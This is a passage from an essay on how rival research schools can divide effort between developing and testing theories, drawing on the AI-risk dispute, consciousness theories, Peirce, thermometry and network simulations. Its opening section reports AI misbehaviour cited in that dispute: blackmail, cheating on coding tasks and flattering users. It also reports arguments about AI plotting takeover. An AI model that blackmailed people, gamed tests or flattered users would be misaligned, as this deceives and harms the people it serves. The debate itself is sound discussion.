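The dispute became more public in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, complained that the book's theory made no testable predictions about AI systems weaker than a superintelligence, and called its method closer to theology than science. Yudkowsky and Soares had cited AI misbehaviour, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users, as the sort of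 thing to expect if AIs have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues replied that all of this behaviour was distinctly human.

The two sides compared the theory with different rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares contrasted it with the view that it is easy to make AIs nice, and the list is some evidence against that view. Barnett and colleagues contrasted it with the view that AIs have human drives, which would lead people to expect much of the same misbehaviour. Both sides could be right about their own comparison. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply, S.K. offered a better candidate for an alien drive, a chatbot's obsession with spirals, and argued that human drives wouldn't be very reassuring, given what humans have done to each other.

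Barnett and colleagues also argue that the theory would most naturally predict that people would catch AI plotting to kill everyone, yet millions use it every day and hardly ever do. This argument seems to conflict with calling the theory unfalsifiable, unless they mean that its supporters won't accept the prediction. S.K. replies that no current AI could survive without humans or take over, so it would gain nothing by trying. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival theory gives today's AIs a 99% chance of behaving well. If this theory gives them a 95% chance, good behaviour lowers the odds on it by only about 4%. If it gives them a 50% chance, the odds fall by about half. Supporters could settle this part of the argument by saying which number is closer to what their theory implies, and how it should change as AIs become more capable.

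### When is it worth arguing?

Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one test. In 2021 they discussed whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Someone who had considered the two men's outlooks equally likely to be right, and thought these numbers represented them fairly, should then have considered Yudkowsky's at least twice as likely as Christiano's. If no AI had succeeded, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by about 10%.

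That is modest evidence, but people who disagree about the nature of intelligence can still use it. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* counted the result against Christiano but still judged his overall record somewhat better than Yudkowsky's. The commenter also reported that Christiano now gave only a 40% chance to a slow economic build-up, which he had once defined as the economy doubling over four years before it first doubled in one. Christiano could report that change clearly because he had defined the build-up this way.

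Rivals can agree on a shared question long before they can agree on a test like this. The five-theory paper needed only an organiser and participants willing to answer, and those participants learned that some of them were explaining different things.

Once rival schools share a question, they can look for the claim they disagree about. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about predictions for some time before Ngo explained that he doubted whether the concept was precise enough to yield any. Yudkowsky could then address that doubt without an experiment, by defining the concept well enough for someone else to apply it. Critics of IIT similarly asked its supporters for a measure derived from the theory's own mathematics.

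Rival schools therefore have good reason to discuss early what they are explaining, which of each other's terms they don't understand, and what would change their minds. They can wait to argue about whose theory is true until at least one of them has a theory that an outsider can apply. Muehlhauser's advice to ignore each other makes more sense for that argument, because having it too soon mostly makes each school more committed to its position.

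## How should effort be divided between developing and testing?

Making a theory definite enough for an outsider to apply can take years, and its supporters could spend those years running experiments or working on something else. Deciding when to test therefore partly means deciding how to spend limited time and money.

### Try the cheap tests first

In an 1879 note, Charles Sanders Peirce set out an economic model for choosing between research projects. Wible (1994), who describes the note in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, thinks it may have been the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

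In a 1901 text, reprinted as *C.S. Peirce • The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (2013), Peirce observed that disproving one hypothesis may take several able people their whole working lives. Since there may be a huge number of hypotheses, he thought we might as well give up unless people are good at guessing which ones to try. He believed people have an instinct for this, at least about mechanical forces and about how people and some animals think and feel. There are more than 200 theories of consciousness, which suggests that this instinct is limited.

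Peirce advised starting with the simplest hypothesis, partly because its consequences are the easiest to work out and compare with observation. If it is wrong, researchers can rule it out with little effort. He also wrote that they should test a hypothesis that takes two or three days before one that takes a month, even if the quicker one seems much less likely.

Suppose, for example, that one hypothesis has a 10% chance of being right and takes 3 days to test, while another has a 60% chance and takes 30 days. Researchers who start with the quick test need 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 days on average, because 90% of the time they also have to run the long one. If they start with the long test, they need 30 + 0.4 × 3 = 31.2 days. They should therefore run the quick test first, even though its hypothesis is only one-sixth as likely to be right.

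For an unfinished theory, the test that takes the least effort is often trying to derive a prediction, but it can also be a small pilot study like the one Cogitate's designers could have run.

### What makes a theory worth pursuing?

Researchers also have to consider what they might gain. Larry Laudan, who distinguished pursuing a theory from accepting it, suggested in 1977 that they look at how fast a theory has recently been solving problems. Duerr and Fischer object that this rate depends on how many people are working on the theory. Laudan's rule would have counted against general relativity between about 1925 and 1955, when it made little progress because most physicists were working on other things, but the theory then flourished again.

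Duerr and Fischer would instead weigh a project's expected gain against its expected cost. A project does especially well by this measure if researchers will learn something important whatever the result. Physicists could make this argument for the Large Hadron Collider, because finding the Higgs boson and ruling it out would both have been major results. In *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, Fischer extends this kind of assessment to experiments themselves, including future colliders.

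A theory's benefits are harder to estimate. Duerr and Fischer suggest looking for signs that it could eventually explain a lot, connect separate phenomena or lead to new ideas. Nyrup, who built formal models of these decisions on Peirce's work, similarly argues that explanatory power is mainly a reason to pursue a hypothesis. If a theory would explain a great deal, researchers have more to gain from finding out whether it is true, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true. Many nineteenth-century chemists took this attitude to John Dalton's theory of atoms, which they were willing to use in their research but reluctant to accept (Whitt, 2023).

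Supporters can nearly always see potential in their own theory, so Duerr and Fischer want the judges to be impartial as well as competent. They also expect judges to be consistent, so someone who recommends a theory because it is simple should count simplicity in a rival's favour too. They accept that reasonable people will still rank the same projects differently.

### What would a better test be worth?

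We can be more exact about the value of waiting. Suppose again that a researcher gives a theory a 0.5 chance of being true. The predicted result has a 0.95 chance of occurring if the theory and its auxiliary assumptions all hold, and a 0.5 chance otherwise. We can then measure in bits how much doubtful assumptions weaken this test.

One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A researcher who gives a theory a 0.5 chance has one bit of uncertainty about it, and someone who knows whether it is true has none. For any probability p, the uncertainty is:

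H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A test's value is how much uncertainty we expect it to remove. At p = 0.9, for example, this is 0.47 bits.

If the auxiliary assumptions hold with probability 0.9, belief rises to 0.64 after a success and falls to 0.16 after a failure, as before. That leaves 0.939 bits of uncertainty after a success and 0.634 after a failure. The prediction succeeds with probability 0.905 if the theory is true and 0.5 if it is false, so the overall chance of success is about 0.70. The average uncertainty left is therefore 0.848 bits, so the test is worth 1 − 0.848 = 0.152 bits. The same steps give the other rows:

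| Chance that the auxiliary assumptions hold | Chance of success | Bits left after success | Bits left after failure | Bits left on average | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.990 | 0.982 | 0.987 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 0.961 | 0.039 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 0.848 | 0.152 |

None of these tests comes close to settling the matter, but the test in the last row is worth about eleven times as much as the one in the top row. With a prior of 0.05, which may be more realistic for a new theory, the two values fall to about 0.003 and 0.026 bits, but the better test is still worth about ten times as much.

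Now suppose a test takes two years. One team starts testing immediately, when its assumptions have a 0.3 probability of holding, and keeps testing. A second team develops the theory until that probability is 0.9, then runs a single test. The first team needs 11.3 tests, or 22.6 years, to learn as much as the second team learns from one. Since the second team's test takes two years, developing first is faster as long as development takes less than about 20.6 years.

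This assumes that every repeat is as informative as the first test. Repeating a study with the same doubtful questionnaire may add hardly anything, in which case the comparison overstates the value of early testing.

The twenty-year limit on putting off testing depends on a very large improvement. If development raises the probability only from 0.3 to 0.5, the limit is less than four years. Development may also fail. If it has a one in five chance of reaching 0.9 and otherwise achieves nothing, the later test is worth only 0.041 bits on average, and the limit is again about four years. Someone who has to make a decision in two years also can't use a better test that will be ready in ten.

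The calculation also counts only what a test reveals about the theory. In practice, early tests often improve the auxiliary assumptions too. A first study that shows why a questionnaire confuses people may be worth far more than 0.013 bits, because it improves later studies.

The most serious problem is that supporters usually supply the numbers themselves. They could sincerely say that five more years will take them from 0.3 to 0.9, then say the same thing five years later. An outsider can check whether they have fixed a weakness they named earlier, but not whether the 0.3 was right.

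### How thermometers and theories improved each other

Researchers can start testing before they finish developing. In the history of the thermometer, for example, people alternated between the two when they had neither a reliable instrument nor a good theory of what it measured. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* summarises the account in *Inventing Temperature*, a book by the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang.

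To mark a scale on a thermometer, people needed temperatures that never varied, and the boiling point of water seemed a natural choice. But in 1776 even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, suspected that dissolved air was part of the problem. He spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out, hardly ever putting it down. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. Researchers eventually got a more reliable standard by measuring the steam instead of the water, at a specified pressure.

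Experimenters still had to choose what to put in the thermometer. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water can disagree at temperatures in between. To find out which liquid expands evenly, an experimenter would need a thermometer already known to be accurate.

In the nineteenth century the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault made progress without solving this problem. He checked whether thermometers of the same kind agreed when he varied how he made them. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. This was a good reason to rely on air thermometers for the time being, though it didn't prove that they were right.

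Others made assumptions that they couldn't yet check. To measure the freezing point of mercury, Henry Cavendish had to assume that mercury contracted regularly all the way down to it. Claude Pouillet later compared an air thermometer, an electrical one and several filled with alcohol, and they all gave a freezing point of about −40°C. William Thomson, who also proposed the vortex atom, defined an absolute temperature scale using a theory of heat engines. He revised it after James Joule's work on energy, and his experiments with Joule then helped connect it to real gas thermometers.

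Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". Researchers start with imperfect knowledge, use it to learn something, and use what they learned to correct the knowledge they started with. Thermometry improved this way for decades before anyone could say what temperature was. In terms of the calculation, people raised the probability of their auxiliary assumptions largely by using their instruments.

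Consciousness researchers could borrow Regnault's method by taking several measures of awareness, varying the conditions, and seeing which measures continue to agree. They wouldn't need to decide first which theory is true. Agreement wouldn't prove the measures right, since they might share an error, as the observers of N-rays did. If awareness isn't a single quantity, as McKilliam worries, the measures may never converge, which would also be worth knowing.

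### Dividing the work between people

A field can develop one theory while testing another only if its members don't all make the same choice. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines that an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier in 1787 reduced the probability of the phlogiston theory from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist followed the evidence, they would all switch to Lavoisier's theory as soon as they heard the result. Kitcher thinks this would have been bad for chemistry, because nobody would be left to find out whether a theory only slightly less probable than its rival could recover.

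One solution is for all the chemists to believe the better-supported theory while some of them keep working on the other. Kitcher replies that this doesn't explain why any particular chemist would volunteer to work on the less likely theory. Someone who wants only to hold true beliefs should work on the theory that is more likely to be true. Working on the other makes sense for someone who cares about what the whole community discovers, or who wants something else, such as a prize.

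Kitcher's model shows how the desire for a prize could help. Suppose 20 chemists want to know the structure of a molecule, and there are two methods, only one of which can work. With n people using it, a method succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited help and k measures how quickly extra people make a difference. Let p be 0.6 for the better method and 0.3 for the other, and let k be 0.2 for both:

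| Chemists using the better method | Chemists using the other method | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 59% |
| 15 | 5 | 76% |
| 12 | 8 | 79% |

The last row is the best possible division. If each chemist chose the method with the better prospects, they would all end up in the top row. But suppose they want a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. With 20 people on the better method, each has about a 3% chance of winning, and the first to switch would have about 5%. People will keep switching until 15 remain, when nobody can improve their chances by moving. The chemists would then do nearly as well as if they had been divided in the best possible way.

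The result changes if a method needs several people before it makes any progress, which seems likely for a theory that still needs definitions, a model and new measures. Nobody then gains by switching to it alone, and a large community can get stuck with everyone on the same method. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this by moving their whole group at once. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, adds that scientists can't easily switch methods, so training and other institutional arrangements matter too. An experimenter who has spent twenty years working with scanners, for example, would find it hard to start building formal models.

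Kitcher admits that his model is highly idealised, and real scientists don't know these probabilities. The model supports keeping some people on an unpopular theory when that theory has a reasonable chance of success and extra people on the popular one would add little, but it doesn't support keeping people on every theory.

### Can news travel too fast?

*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) argues that a research community needs some people to keep working on a theory that seems to have failed. Zollman's historical example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most researchers dropped the idea after a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s, after Warren used a different stain and saw the bacteria.

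His simulations show how a group can give up too soon. He described an earlier version in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, first published in 2007. The group's members are like doctors choosing between an old drug that works for 50% of patients and a new one that, unknown to them, works for 50.1%. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug they currently think is better. They then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.

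The new drug cures on average only one more patient in 1,000 than the old drug, but chance often changes the total by 16 or more. In about 46% of trials, the new drug cures fewer than half the patients. If some early results are bad and everyone hears about them, all the doctors may go back to the old drug. Nobody then collects more evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. With ten doctors who share all their results, the group settles on the better drug about 89% of the time. If each doctor hears from only two others, this rises to about 97%, because bad luck in one part of the group is less likely to discourage everyone.

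Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with different numbers and found that the benefit of sharing less appears only when the problem is very hard. This limits the support the simulations give to Muehlhauser's advice that rival schools should ignore each other. With six doctors, the benefit falls to about 2 percentage points if the new drug works for 51% of patients, and vanishes at 53%. It also shrinks in large groups. With 100 doctors and the original drugs, those who share everything choose correctly 99.12% of the time, against 100% for those with two contacts each. Those who share everything also agree much sooner, in about 20 rounds rather than 1,977.

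Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that communities shouldn't try to improve their research by communicating less. Collecting more data works better, and so does having people try options they don't currently favour. Temporary disagreement, however, does help across the models. Zollman found that stubborn scientists can keep a good theory from being abandoned even when everyone shares results. But if scientists are stubborn and also hear little from each other, they may never agree.

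Later work supports this more cautious view. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared five ways to stop a group from settling on a bad theory too early and found that greater accuracy often requires far more resources. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, writes that there is no simple relationship between how a community communicates and what it comes to believe.

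What researchers share may matter more than how they divide their effort. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated 16 chemists choosing between phlogiston and oxygen. Half measured how much gas a burning substance took up, and half measured how its mass changed. When the chemists told each other only what each theory predicted, those who measured gas favoured phlogiston and those who measured mass favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen, the theory that fitted the simulated world.

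Supporters of rival theories of consciousness are in a similar position, because they tend to use different methods and so see different evidence. They could learn something by telling each other how confident they are in each theory and why. But people can pass on misplaced confidence, as Zollman's doctors in effect do.

A more basic limitation here is that the theories in these simulations are already finished. Prescribing a drug doesn't improve it, and the simulated chemists can't redefine phlogiston. Supporters of a real theory can improve it, which is another reason to keep a few people working on one that has failed an early test. But they can also keep adjusting it to avoid failure, which the simulations don't model either.

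### Stopping development from going on forever

Communities that protect unfinished theories need some way to limit the protection, and a deadline is the simplest. Feyerabend objected to Lakatos that any time limit would be arbitrary, but this is less of a problem for a grant than for a verdict on a theory. A funder who stops paying after six years is claiming only that the money would probably do more good elsewhere, not that the theory is false, and someone else can still take the theory up.

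Funders can make a deadline less arbitrary by dividing a grant into stages. Suppose 20 theories each need six years of development, and 4 of them will become testable. Funding all 20 to the end takes 120 years of work, or 30 for each success. Suppose instead that the funder reviews every theory after two years, and the reviewers keep 3 of the 4 that will become testable and 4 of the 16 others. The total falls to 20 × 2 + 7 × 4 = 68 years, or about 23 for each success. The community loses one good theory but frees 52 years of work for other projects. If the reviewers did no better than chance, the reviews would only increase the years of work per success.

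Reviewers will do better if they have something definite to check. After two years, they could ask whether an outsider can now derive a prediction from the theory, or whether two measures of its main concept agree. They shouldn't ask for a successful experiment at this stage, because that would encourage supporters to choose one that couldn't fail. Rivals could make good reviewers, since they know the field and don't want to be generous. But they should judge only whether the supporters have done what they promised, and the funder should ask someone neutral to check their judgement.

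If journals publish only successful tests, a theory's supporters have a reason to delay testing until they are sure of success. Some journals now offer "registered reports", in which reviewers assess the plan for a study before anyone collects the data, and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. This makes early testing less risky for a researcher's career. But registered reports don't stop researchers from filling gaps in their theory with arbitrary numbers, which Scheel and colleagues saw happen with preregistration.

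A journal could help by publishing development work separately. Authors would define their terms, derive what they could, and name the weakest step in the derivation, without having to present the work as a test. When they submitted a second paper on the same theory, the editor could ask what had happened to that step. It would be useful to learn that the step was harder than they had expected, but if they had stopped mentioning it, they would need to explain why.
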